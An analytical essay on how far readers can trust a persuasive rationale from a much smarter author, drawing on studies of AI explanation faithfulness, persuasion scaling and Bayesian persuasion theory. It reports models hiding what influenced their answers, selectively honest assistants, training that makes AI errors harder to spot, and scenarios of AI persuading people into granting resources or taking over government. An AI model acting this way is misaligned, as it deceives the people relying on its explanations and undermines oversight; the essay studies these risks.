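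Some radiologists instead saw a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, far more often than with either of the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options gives an illusion of completeness. A rationale that names five hazards of the power plant and deals properly with each might create the same illusion, so that nobody looks for a sixth.

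Radiologists have seen thousands of scans and learned the outcomes of many of those cases. Engineers would lack this advantage with an unfamiliar machine such as an alien power plant, which no one has seen run for eighty years.

### Stated reasons and real reasons

A radiologist who reads an AI's reasoning might assume that this reasoning led to the diagnosis. Researchers can test such assumptions by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, the hint influenced it, and an honest account of its reasons would mention the hint.

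*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises evidence that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models justify biased answers without acknowledging what biased them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested political persuasion, studied models trained to reason at length before answering. When these models used a hint, they admitted it less than 20% of the time.

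*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning more exactly. The question should influence the answer only through the written reasoning. Otherwise the reasoning can fit the answer perfectly and still be a rationalisation. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

Some findings are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but also that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

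For some parts of a rationale, it doesn't matter how the author arrived at the design. A proof is valid however someone found it, and physicists can check a calculation of the plant's output without knowing why the sender made it. The real reasons matter more when readers use the explanation to decide what they can safely ignore or change. Suppose the sender explains a valve's position by saying that it makes maintenance easier. Engineers confirm that it does, and move the valve to suit a local building code. If the original position also kept the by-product out of the groundwater, the engineers have caused a disaster by relying on a reason that was true but incomplete.

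The sender has to work out a power plant's design, but the rationale is a separate text and may not faithfully reflect that work. The sender can write it after finishing the design and choose what to include. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models, whose explanations usually give reasons why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. Recipients of a radio message also can't use the hint test, because they would have to put the same question to the sender twice.

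### When explanations help people catch mistakes

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from logic problems. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. People who also saw the AI's explanations corrected 47.5%, still less than half, and accepted more of the right answers (89% instead of 63%). Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers and 60% for the AI itself. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

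The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. People who read AI-written explanations corrected only 16% of the wrong answers. This was the lowest rate for any type of help, though the differences between types were not significant. In a smaller study of the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

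The most likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage and see where it goes wrong. Checking a verbal description against a pattern of shapes is much harder.

This fits a cost-benefit theory that *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) describes, in which people check an AI's answer only if the likely gain is worth the effort. Explanations are less effective when checking them takes more effort than it seems worth. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when they have more to gain from checking. Governments considering ten thousand power plants have far more to gain from checking than someone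 earning a few dollars in an online study, but no explanation can make it easy to find out what the by-products will do to groundwater in eighty years.

A few of the AI's mistakes in Kim and colleagues' experiment were very easy to find. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half of South Americans in Brazil. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. The contradictions lowered agreement from 83% for consistent explanations to 70%, but most people still accepted the wrong answers.

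Links to outside sources also helped when there was no explanation, lowering agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raising agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 77%. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested whether explanations by an AI or extracts from a document helped people check the AI's answers against that document. Compared with the document alone, explanations increased reliance on the AI and were associated with poorer error detection, while extracts reduced reliance. But when answers combined several pieces of information, people were slightly less accurate with either kind of help than with the document alone.

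Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found no sign that more capable models write explanations that are easier to check. They measured how well a model's explanations help a rater judge whether its answers are correct. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, averaged equally across the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer therefore scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

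Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Stronger models may fail mostly on hard questions, where mistakes are hard to see, and the score only partly corrects for this. But preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of response that evaluators prefer, had a similar effect within a single small model. Before this training, the model's explanations led raters to catch 72% of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they had at first accepted. Afterwards, the figure was 60%. Zhu and colleagues think the training makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the mistakes.

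Most of the raters were other AI models. In a small test, 19 students correctly judged 84% of answers to competition math problems without explanations and 81% with them.

Changing the style of the explanations or how confident the model sounded did not make mistakes easier to catch, but adding information from outside the explanation did. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had the model compare its solution with its other attempts at the same problem to expose contradictions. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check. An engineer can do something similar with an AI by asking it for the same design several times and comparing the results. Astronomers who receive a message have only one version of the design, and whoever wrote the explanation chose what to include in it.

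## How much further could a far smarter arguer go?

The experiments on persuasion and explanation used arguers at or slightly above human level. An advanced AI or an old alien civilisation might be far better. Nobody knows the *headroom*, meaning how much more persuasive an arguer could be than the best so far. Measuring it directly would require such an arguer, so people reason about it from human talent, evolution and the trend in existing models.

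### The argument for large headroom

Several writers have each supplied part of the argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. People who can't imagine an argument that would make them build a dangerous machine have only failed to find one themselves.
2. A far smarter author can consider many more candidate arguments, and can predict better how readers will react to each.
3. Such an author can choose when to be honest, telling the truth wherever readers can check and misleading them only where they can't.
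4. The best human persuaders are nowhere near the limit of what is possible.

If all of this is true, there is probably a text that would get careful people to build a harmful design, and a sufficiently capable author could find it.

Yudkowsky designed the AI-box game to show that people can't rule out a persuasive argument just because they can't imagine one. That doesn't mean such an argument exists. No accountant can think of an argument that would convince them that 17 is an even number, and there probably isn't one. It is much harder to rule out a convincing argument for a false claim about groundwater eighty years from now.

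An ordinary AI assistant is the clearest example of an author that can choose when to be honest. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, describes an assistant that answers correctly on everyday matters where its user knows the truth. The user therefore starts to rely on it where they don't know the truth, and eventually lets it filter their news. Engineers who had checked a hundred equations in a rationale and found them all correct would be in much the same position when they reached the chapter on waste.

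### What a bigger search would add

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020) gives a reason to expect that a bigger search for persuasion strategies would find much better ones. It compares some strategies to a complex engine, which works well only after long refinement. Human persuaders never have enough data or time for that refinement, but an AI with access to millions of conversations would. In Kokotajlo's invented example, a system learns that people of a certain type get flustered when challenged to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness. If it then responds sympathetically and changes the subject, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% normally. Kokotajlo still expects progress to be gradual and defences to improve as well.

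Existing data allow a rough estimate of what search alone could add. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 fixed messages on 25,982 people. The messages were written by 24 language models and covered American political issues. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, but the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after allowing for the issue and the model.

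Suppose an author drafts *n* such messages and sends the one it expects to work best. If the effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain over an average message is 3.4 × *r* × *m*, where *r* is the correlation between the author's predictions and the real effects, and *m* is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* drafts exceeds the mean.

| Drafts (*n*) | *m* | Gain if predictions are perfect (*r* = 1) | Gain if predictions are poor (*r* = 0.3) |
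|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 5.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 11.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 16.6 points | 5.0 points |

These gains are probably too high, because some of the variation comes from small models that wrote nonsense. Nobody knows, either, whether the bell curve still holds for the best of a million drafts. Still, the table shows that understanding readers helps more than writing many drafts. An author who predicts readers poorly gains less from a million drafts than one who predicts them perfectly gains from twelve.

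In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a small search of this kind by having their models choose each reply from a dozen or more drafts. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones, perhaps because their drafts were too alike. A superior mind might think of kinds of argument that no current model would draft, and we can't use this arithmetic to estimate how much those would add.

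### Are the best humans near the limit?

Scott Alexander argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that the most persuasive humans are not at the limit of persuasion. He wrote the piece after helping with a well-known scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. He treats persuasion as an ordinary skill and Bill Clinton as a rare talent at it, as Usain Bolt is at running. If a law of nature capped running at 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, so his record reflects the number of humans to draw from rather than a physical limit. Alexander thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of charisma were exactly at Clinton's level.

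In text conversations, however, human persuaders do perform at similar levels. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 2026, their statistical model estimated the spread among elite debaters at zero. Across all types of persuader, the standard deviation within a type was about 0.7 points. By Alexander's test, that looks like a ceiling. Yet AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, so the ceiling applied to humans typing in a chat window, and readers could be moved further.

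AI's lead came from how much it wrote. That may not be an advantage in a written rationale, because a human team with ten years could also write several thousand pages. A more persuasive rationale would need better content, and there is little evidence that AI's content is better. In the 2024 experiment, no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those the researchers had written.

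### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski attacked the idea of large headroom in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI. In Cegłowski's summary of Bostrom's scenario, a machine models human emotions and intellect so well that it can persuade people to give it access to factories or synthesise DNA for it. Cegłowski replies with Stephen Hawking's cat. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than his cat, but if it didn't want to get into its carrier, he couldn't have talked it into going, even if he had spent his career on feline motivation. (Einstein's cat, also in the talk, makes a different point. Einstein could have used force, and the cat might still have won.)

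The obvious reply is that cats don't act on language, whereas humans take medicines, buy shares and build bridges because of things they have read. People also want cheap energy, but a cat has no use for a carrier. Cat owners often succeed when they put food in the carrier, and a design that offers an attractive benefit works in a similar way. Cegłowski's own experience is also poor evidence of human resistance to persuasion, since he recalls pulling over on dark roads because late-night radio had convinced him that a UFO was about to abduct him.

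Another of his points is stronger. If the gap is big enough, he says, a superior mind may be no more able to think like a human than we are to think like a cat. An intelligent mind doesn't automatically know what frightens or attracts a different kind of creature. An AI that learned from human writing has that knowledge about humans, but an alien may not.

### Evolved resistance

Barnes objects that evolution should have left few easy tricks for a newcomer to find, because our ancestors gained from manipulating others and suffered when others manipulated them. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, adds that humans faced no such evolutionary pressure to be good at mathematics, and so expects AI to surpass humans in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. Barnes also mentions MKUltra, a secret American research programme that sought extreme methods of manipulation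 with little success, though Barnes doubts that it was carefully run.

This is a good reason to doubt that any short text works like a hypnotic spell. But Barnes limits the claim to short interactions with people we don't trust. A committee that has spent years on a rationale, and has confirmed everything in it that it could, is no longer in that situation. Evolution also can't have prepared anyone to judge a technical document thousands of pages long. And Cegłowski himself points out, in a different argument, that machines can outperform what evolution produced, as a motorcycle outruns a cheetah.

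### Diminishing returns from bigger models

The 2024 experiment found that large models were not far more persuasive than small ones, which is evidence against the idea that greater intelligence makes an arguer much more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two leading models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, although the researchers assumed that they were over 40 times as large.

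Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that larger models had a small advantage because smaller ones sometimes wrote incoherently or went off topic. After adjusting for this, they found no significant effect of model size. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so the researchers predicted that fixed messages would soon reach a ceiling of about 12 points.

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but each further point takes far more computing power than the last. At the 2025 conversations' rate of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, going from 12 points to 24 would take roughly 35 million times as much. The predicted ceiling depends on the coherence score, which doesn't distinguish a brilliant argument from a competent one. The researchers also did not train the models to persuade, and they accepted that the ceiling might be higher for models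 that were.

Model size is also a poor proxy for the ability people worry about, because post-training can matter more. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness among models post-trained by their own developers. So a small change in training might greatly increase persuasiveness, but a much more capable model might not be any more persuasive.

### Learning without feedback

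An arguer gets better by finding out which arguments worked. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train a model to predict persuasion. But people may not really believe what they report straight after a chat, and Barnes notes that data on lasting changes that affect their actions is much harder to collect.

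An arguer would get even less feedback from decisions to build. Governments consider few power plants of an unfamiliar kind, and each decision would take years. The arguer would have to practise on easier cases, and the lessons might not carry over. In the petition experiments, lessons about changing people's opinions didn't carry over even to getting their signatures.

The arguer could practise on simulated people instead of real ones. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an accurate simulation of a reader would make persuasion an optimisation problem, in which the arguer tries many arguments and keeps the ones that work. But a forum discussion of *my brush with superhuman persuasion* includes a warning that simulated users can be exploited in ways that don't work on humans. Nobody knows how much practice on real people a superior mind would still need.

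Kokotajlo points out that an attacker who steals a copy of an AI can try inputs on it until one makes it agree to a request, which presumably wouldn't be possible with a human. Recipients who had an AI read the message for them would be open to the same attack if the author had a copy of that AI.

### People who simply refuse

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has little patience with people who say they would simply choose not to be persuaded. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), he argues that it is unfair for critics to demand that an AI convince everyone through text alone, without any setup. A real AI could arrange a favourable setting, or tell a human what to say through an earpiece. He also thinks critics wrongly assume that because persuasion has an upper limit, we must already be near it.

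That is a fair complaint about AI in general, but the author of a fixed message has only text. People can also refuse to build. The role-plays suggest that some people who intend to refuse will give in, though not that everyone will. But a large project doesn't need everyone's agreement, and the people who refuse may not be the ones who decide.

Mowshowitz discusses an example similar to the power plant. Adrien Ecoffet asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion and in under ten years, with existing construction technology. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said no. He found it unrealistic that an AI would reform California's environmental review law and then steer tens of billions of dollars cleanly through the state government. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could do it, but would have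 to take over at least the state government along the way.

Neither has any data, but the railway does show how much persuasion a big project takes. Many institutions have to agree and keep agreeing for years, and some of them gain by refusing. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a similar objection, that society, unlike a computer under attack, notices a new kind of manipulation and pushes back. The essay replies that Lenin and Napoleon took power anyway, and that an AI could support several human allies and drop the ones who make no progress. But Lenin and Napoleon could change their plans as events unfolded, so their success is weak evidence of what a fixed text could do.

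### Why the measurements can't settle it

The two experiments on model size and the contest with human persuaders bear most directly on how much more persuasive an arguer could become, but their 0–100 opinion scale limits the change they can record. Someone who starts at 60 can't rise by more than 40, so the scale couldn't measure an arguer ten times as persuasive as today's. Current models haven't reached that limit. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at first by 26.5. They mention theories that put hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, but their data don't show where such limits would be.

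Any estimate for a far superior arguer also extrapolates well beyond the data. The 2024 researchers looked for a bend in their curve and found none, but they could check only the models they had. A curve that turned upwards or flattened at some untested level of ability would fit the same data.

Barnes's 2021 estimates, which Barnes called "very made-up", included a 15% chance of AI that could win people's trust even after they had been warned that it might lie to them. To count, about half of the people who talked to it would have to end up trusting it above other sources for at least a few days. This would also have to become possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, so the 15% is not an estimate of whether it is possible at all.

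### What an AI and an alien would each know

Since the gain from a search depends so much on predicting readers, the two possible authors are in very different positions.

| | AI trained on human writing | Alien author of a fixed message |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what people want | Books, letters, adverts, planning disputes | General biology and physics, perhaps some old television |
| Practice on humans | Possibly millions of conversations | None |
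| Answer to an objection | Within seconds | After decades or centuries, if ever |
| What readers can check about the author | Its past answers, and its answers to repeated questions | Only the message |

The AI's training material probably includes thousands of texts that resemble a rationale, such as grant applications, share prospectuses and evidence to public inquiries, often with a record of what people decided. It doesn't show what the same people would have decided after reading a different argument, but conversations with users can supply some of this information. Barnes warns that training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, so an AI could learn to persuade without anyone intending it to.

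An alien that had never heard of humans could still work out a few things about them. Any species that builds radio telescopes uses energy, checks calculations, and probably trusts a source more when its claims keep turning out to be right. An alien could therefore win some trust by being accurate about physics. It would have much more trouble guessing which side effects its readers would mind, or which of their institutions would have to agree. It also couldn't know how they would feel about hearing from an alien, which matters because the same words can persuade or repel depending on who seems to be speaking. Greater intelligence would help it draw more conclusions from a few television programmes, but wouldn't supply facts about humans that had never reached it.

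An AI trained on human writing is therefore much better placed to persuade people than an alien is, probably even if the alien is far more intelligent. The alien's main advantages are that its readers can't question it or look into its past, and that its technology may be so far ahead of ours that the design needs little argument.

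## What can a reader infer from an argument chosen by someone smarter?

Nobody knows how persuasive an author far smarter than its readers could be, but people reading its rationale for a design have to guess. The right response to a convincing rationale depends on how easily the author could have written a convincing one for a harmful design.

Suppose a thousand messages arrive, each with plans for a power plant. A hundred come from hostile senders whose plants do harm, and nine hundred from honest senders whose plants are safe, so the risk before reading is 10%. Honest senders write a convincing rationale 95% of the time, which makes 855 convincing rationales for safe plants. If hostile senders succeed only 5% of the time, they add 5 more, and a plant with a convincing rationale has a 5 in 860 chance of being harmful, or about 0.6%. But if hostile senders also succeed 95% of the time, they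 add 95, and the risk is 95 in 950, or 10%, the same as before reading.

Bayes' rule puts this in general form:

odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of seeing such a convincing rationale if the plant is harmful, divided by the chance of seeing it if the plant is safe. In the first case the ratio is 5/95, so the odds of harm fall from 1:9 to 1:171. In the second case the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

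Suppose a safe plant brings a benefit of 1, a harmful plant causes a loss of 99, and not building has a value of 0. If the plant has a probability *p* of being harmful, the expected value of building is (1 − *p*) − 99*p*, or 1 − 100*p*. Building is better than not building only if *p* is below 1%.

| Hostile senders who write a convincing rationale | Likelihood ratio | Risk after reading | Average result of building |
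|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.6% | +0.4 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 2.3% | −1.3 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | −4.5 |
| 95% | 1 | 10% | −9 |

Readers who think they are in the top row when they are in the bottom one will build, expecting a small gain, and lose 9 on average. Slight overconfidence can be enough to make them build when they shouldn't. Building produces a loss on average once the hostile success rate passes about 9%. Even if readers are fairly sure that hostile senders are clumsy, a 4% chance that a hostile sender is skilful brings the average success rate to about that limit.

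*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats computing resources, natural or artificial, as a key part of what it takes to produce persuasive messages. If that's right, hostile senders should succeed more often the more capable they are, and experience with human swindlers is a poor guide to how often a superior intelligence would succeed. Hostile senders could even be convincing more often than honest ones, who may feel obliged to mention awkward facts. If 95% of hostile rationales were convincing but only 60% of honest ones, a convincing text would raise the probability that its sender is hostile from 10% to 15%.

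Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose 20 of the hundred harmful plants come from senders who believe the plants are safe. These senders write as convincingly as other honest ones, so 19 of their 20 texts persuade the reader. Even if the 80 hostile senders produce only 4 convincing texts, the risk after reading a convincing text is 2.6%, which is too high to justify building the plant. Working out whether the author is lying would not catch the honest mistakes.

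### Evidence that someone has picked out

Readers can confirm some of the facts in a rationale. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a "clever arguer" who is trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave some out. Each fact is evidence, but if listeners treated each one as though they had found it by chance, an arguer with enough facts to choose from could make them believe anything.

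Yudkowsky's solution is to treat the statement as the evidence, and to ask how likely this speaker was to make it. In his example a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. He says the right conclusion could be almost anything, and a few cases bear him out:

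| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head, so the other seven flips were tails | 6% |

If a sender describes three successful trials of the power plant, all three may be genuine, but the readers still need to know how many other trials there were.

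When someone argues live, the point at which they stop is also evidence. In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky describes a listener whose confidence rises with each point and drops sharply at "Therefore...", because the listener then knows that no more points are coming. Another commenter adds that a case only as good as one would expect from balanced evidence should leave the listener at 50%, and a weaker case should push them lower. So if an author had thousands of pages to fill and still wrote an underwhelming chapter on waste, that chapter is evidence against the plant, even if every sentence in it is true.

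A third commenter objected that this kind of inference works only on an arguer less clever than you. If the owner of the other box were secretly paying the arguer, the arguer could make a bad case on purpose. The commenter later narrowed the objection to arguers whose side you don't know. People who receive a single design with a rationale can usually assume that the sender wants it built. If they receive two designs, one with a weak rationale and one with an excellent one, they can be less sure why the sender included the weak one.

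### When an omission gives the sender away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model of a sender who, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes it, can't lie but can leave things out. In the simplest version, being able to leave things out doesn't give the sender an advantage.

Suppose a power plant's contamination grade is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 (clean) to 5 (ruinous), and the sender can prove the grade or omit it but can't fake it. Readers who see no grade start by assuming the average, which is 3. Senders with a 1 or a 2 prove their grade because they don't want readers to assume a 3. The omitted grades then run from 3 to 5 and average 4, so senders with a 3 do better by proving theirs. That raises the average to 4.5, so senders with a 4 prove theirs too. Only senders with a 5 have nothing to gain from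 proving their grade, and readers who follow this reasoning treat a missing grade as a 5.

This depends on the readers knowing that the sender has measured the contamination. If half of all senders never did, many silent senders don't know their grade, and the best guess for a missing grade is about 3.4. A sender with a ruinous plant can then stay silent and pass for one who never measured. Milgrom's later article *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) also considers sellers for whom testing and reporting are costly, which gives them another innocent reason to say nothing.

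An alien might also leave groundwater out of its argument innocently, because it doesn't know that humans drink it. An AI trained on human writing, including many planning disputes about wells, would know this, so readers should worry more if its rationale never mentions groundwater.

The power plant also fits the model poorly in two other ways. The model assumes that readers can verify the facts when they receive them, but nobody can verify the state of an aquifer eighty years from now. It also assumes that readers notice when something is missing. In the example they know that a grade exists, but a real rationale leaves out countless subjects, most of them irrelevant, and readers who assumed the worst about every one would reject every project.

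### Readers who know how the sender chose the evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow instead let the sender design the investigation. Their sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt. She would acquit everyone if she had no further evidence, and would convict 30 defendants in every 100 after a complete investigation.

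The prosecutor can double that without lying. He chooses tests that incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminating results are wrong, but she convicts all 60 defendants because a 50% chance of guilt is just enough for her. (The model assumes that she convicts when she is indifferent. Otherwise, he could make the tests very slightly more accurate.) She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

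The judge does all this knowing exactly what the prosecutor is doing. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), the sender chooses a test, and the receiver sees which test it is before seeing the result. The receiver can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly. The only restriction this places on the sender is that the receiver's beliefs after the result must average out to her initial belief. Here the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and 0% in 40, which averages to her initial 30%.

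The judge decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so on average she has lost nothing. A rational receiver who knows how the sender generated the evidence is never worse off on average for seeing it, because she can always ignore it. But she may also gain nothing, like the judge, who could have decided all 100 cases correctly after a complete investigation.

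The same method gives a limit on how many harmful power plants the sender can get built. Of the thousand plants, the sender can arrange a test that passes all 900 safe ones and 9 of the 100 harmful ones. The risk among plants that pass is then just under 1%, so the readers build all 909. If a tenth harmful plant passed, the risk would go over 1% and they would build none. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit to a test does at least as well as with any other form of communication. No sender, however intelligent, can get more than about nine of the 100 harmful plants built if the readers' beliefs are *well calibrated*, meaning that things they consider 1% likely happen 1% of the time.

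This is probably the most useful result in the theory for anyone worried about a superior mind, but it requires readers to know how the sender chose the evidence. That is realistic for drug trials, which researchers must register before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider the results. But whoever writes a rationale may already know how the plant behaves and can choose the facts afterwards. Readers also need calibrated beliefs, which normally come from experience, and nobody has past alien messages to learn from. Nor can a committee have a calibrated belief about groundwater if it has never thought of it. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post applying the model to persuasive AI, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expects that in most cases it will be practically impossible even to define the set of possible states of the world.

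Kamenica and Gentzkow draw the same boundary, writing that if persuasion systematically harms the people being persuaded, that suggests limited rationality may be involved.

### New explanations of known facts

A rationale also gives readers an interpretation of facts, including facts they have collected themselves. The closest match to a rationale is the model of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019). The persuader offers an explanation of data that everyone already has, and can't add or hide any data. The receivers adopt his explanation if it makes the data more probable than their own explanation does.

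In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor assumes, correctly, that the entrepreneur has had the same unknown chance of success throughout. Starting with no idea what that chance is, the investor should give the sixth company a 57% chance of success. The persuader suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. An investor who chooses the account that fits the record better will choose this false one, because it makes the exact sequence of failures and successes about five times as likely as the true account does (8.3% compared with 1.7%).

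The false account fits better because the persuader saw the results before deciding where to draw the line. Schwartzstein and Sunderam think the management bestseller *Good to Great* may owe its appeal to this. Its author picked 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. By Schwartzstein and Sunderam's calculation, the idea that these firms had made a leap explained their returns eight times better than the idea that they hadn't changed. In the nearly twenty years after the book came out, the same firms did slightly worse than average.

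This method can change beliefs only so far, because an explanation that makes the data unsurprising can't also change people's minds very much. If receivers are open to any explanation, a persuader can raise their belief in something to at most their starting belief divided by the probability that their own explanation gives to the data. Suppose investors think that 20% of funds are good, and their own explanation gives a 35% chance of the high returns they have just seen from a fund. A broker can raise their belief that the fund is good to at most 57% (20 divided by 35). A broker who claimed that only good funds have high returns would be implying that high returns occur just 20% of the time, which fits the data worse than the investors' own explanation.

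This limit does little to protect the engineers in the power plant example. They start out 90% sure that the plant is safe and need to be 99% sure. The limit allows that small change unless their own explanation gives the data a probability above 91%. Suppose test wells near a prototype show odd mineral readings, which the engineers would have expected about half the time. According to the rationale, such readings always appear around a sound plant and hardly ever around a leaking one. This explanation fits the readings better than the engineers' own, so in the model they adopt it and build the plant. Real engineers would reject an explanation that broke the laws of physics, but many explanations of an odd reading are consistent with those laws.

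Collecting more data helps only if the data can be interpreted in just one way. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough unambiguous data will rule out any false conclusion, while enough ambiguous data lets a persuader reach almost any conclusion that the unambiguous data haven't ruled out. A measurement of the plant's output is unambiguous, while eighty years of groundwater records from another planet, with different rocks, would be ambiguous.

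Critics can offer rival explanations, but readers may then learn nothing from the evidence. In the usual theory of the courtroom, two biased sides between them bring out all the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works nearly as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when two sides compete over what ambiguous evidence means, each can offer an account that fits what the jury already believed, and the jury ends up deciding as it would have without that evidence. For the power plant, this would be a fairly good outcome. Readers who fall back on a 10% risk won't build a dangerous plant, although they won't build a safe one either.

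The model assumes quite gullible people, who can't come up with explanations beyond the one they started with, don't discount a biased source, and ignore the fact that the persuader saw the data first. Schwartzstein and Sunderam tried relaxing some of these assumptions. When people demand a better fit from a persuader with a known bias, they become less responsive to all data, so the scepticism can backfire, and the persuader can still mislead them. A persuader who must give everyone the same message has a harder time if people differ in what they believe or in how they explain the data, which gives a broadcast a small advantage over a private chat.

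### The mistakes that manipulation needs

A calibrated reader who knows how an author chose the evidence can still be unlucky, and will build about nine harmful plants in a thousand messages. She may also learn much less than the author could have told her. But on average, reading the message won't leave her worse off than not receiving it. An author can make readers worse off on average only if they make a mistake.

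The obvious mistake is to overestimate how hard it is to write a false rationale. Readers can also take selected facts for a fair sample, or fail to notice that a subject is missing. And they can prefer an explanation because it fits the facts, without considering that the author already knew those facts and was free to fit the explanation to them. Each of these mistakes leads readers to underestimate the chance that they would be reading the same text if the plant were harmful.

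An author's intelligence does damage only to the extent that readers misjudge it. They are likely to misjudge it more as the gap grows, because they have to estimate how convincing they would find arguments they couldn't think of themselves. The AI-box players were bad at this even when both sides were human. Checking an argument step by step can help, because it is harder to write a false rationale that survives the check. Overestimating the author is also a mistake, but it causes readers to miss out on benefits rather than come to harm.

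### Refusing to be convinced

Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019) defends people who decline to follow good arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and thought he was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, then the rebuttals to those, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. They were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell true arguments from false ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

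He points out that this is correct by Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and you keep your original belief. The bottom row of the first table shows this case, where the risk stays at 10%. His experience with the cranks also roughly measured the likelihood ratio, because someone who finds four incompatible theories convincing knows that at least three of them are false.

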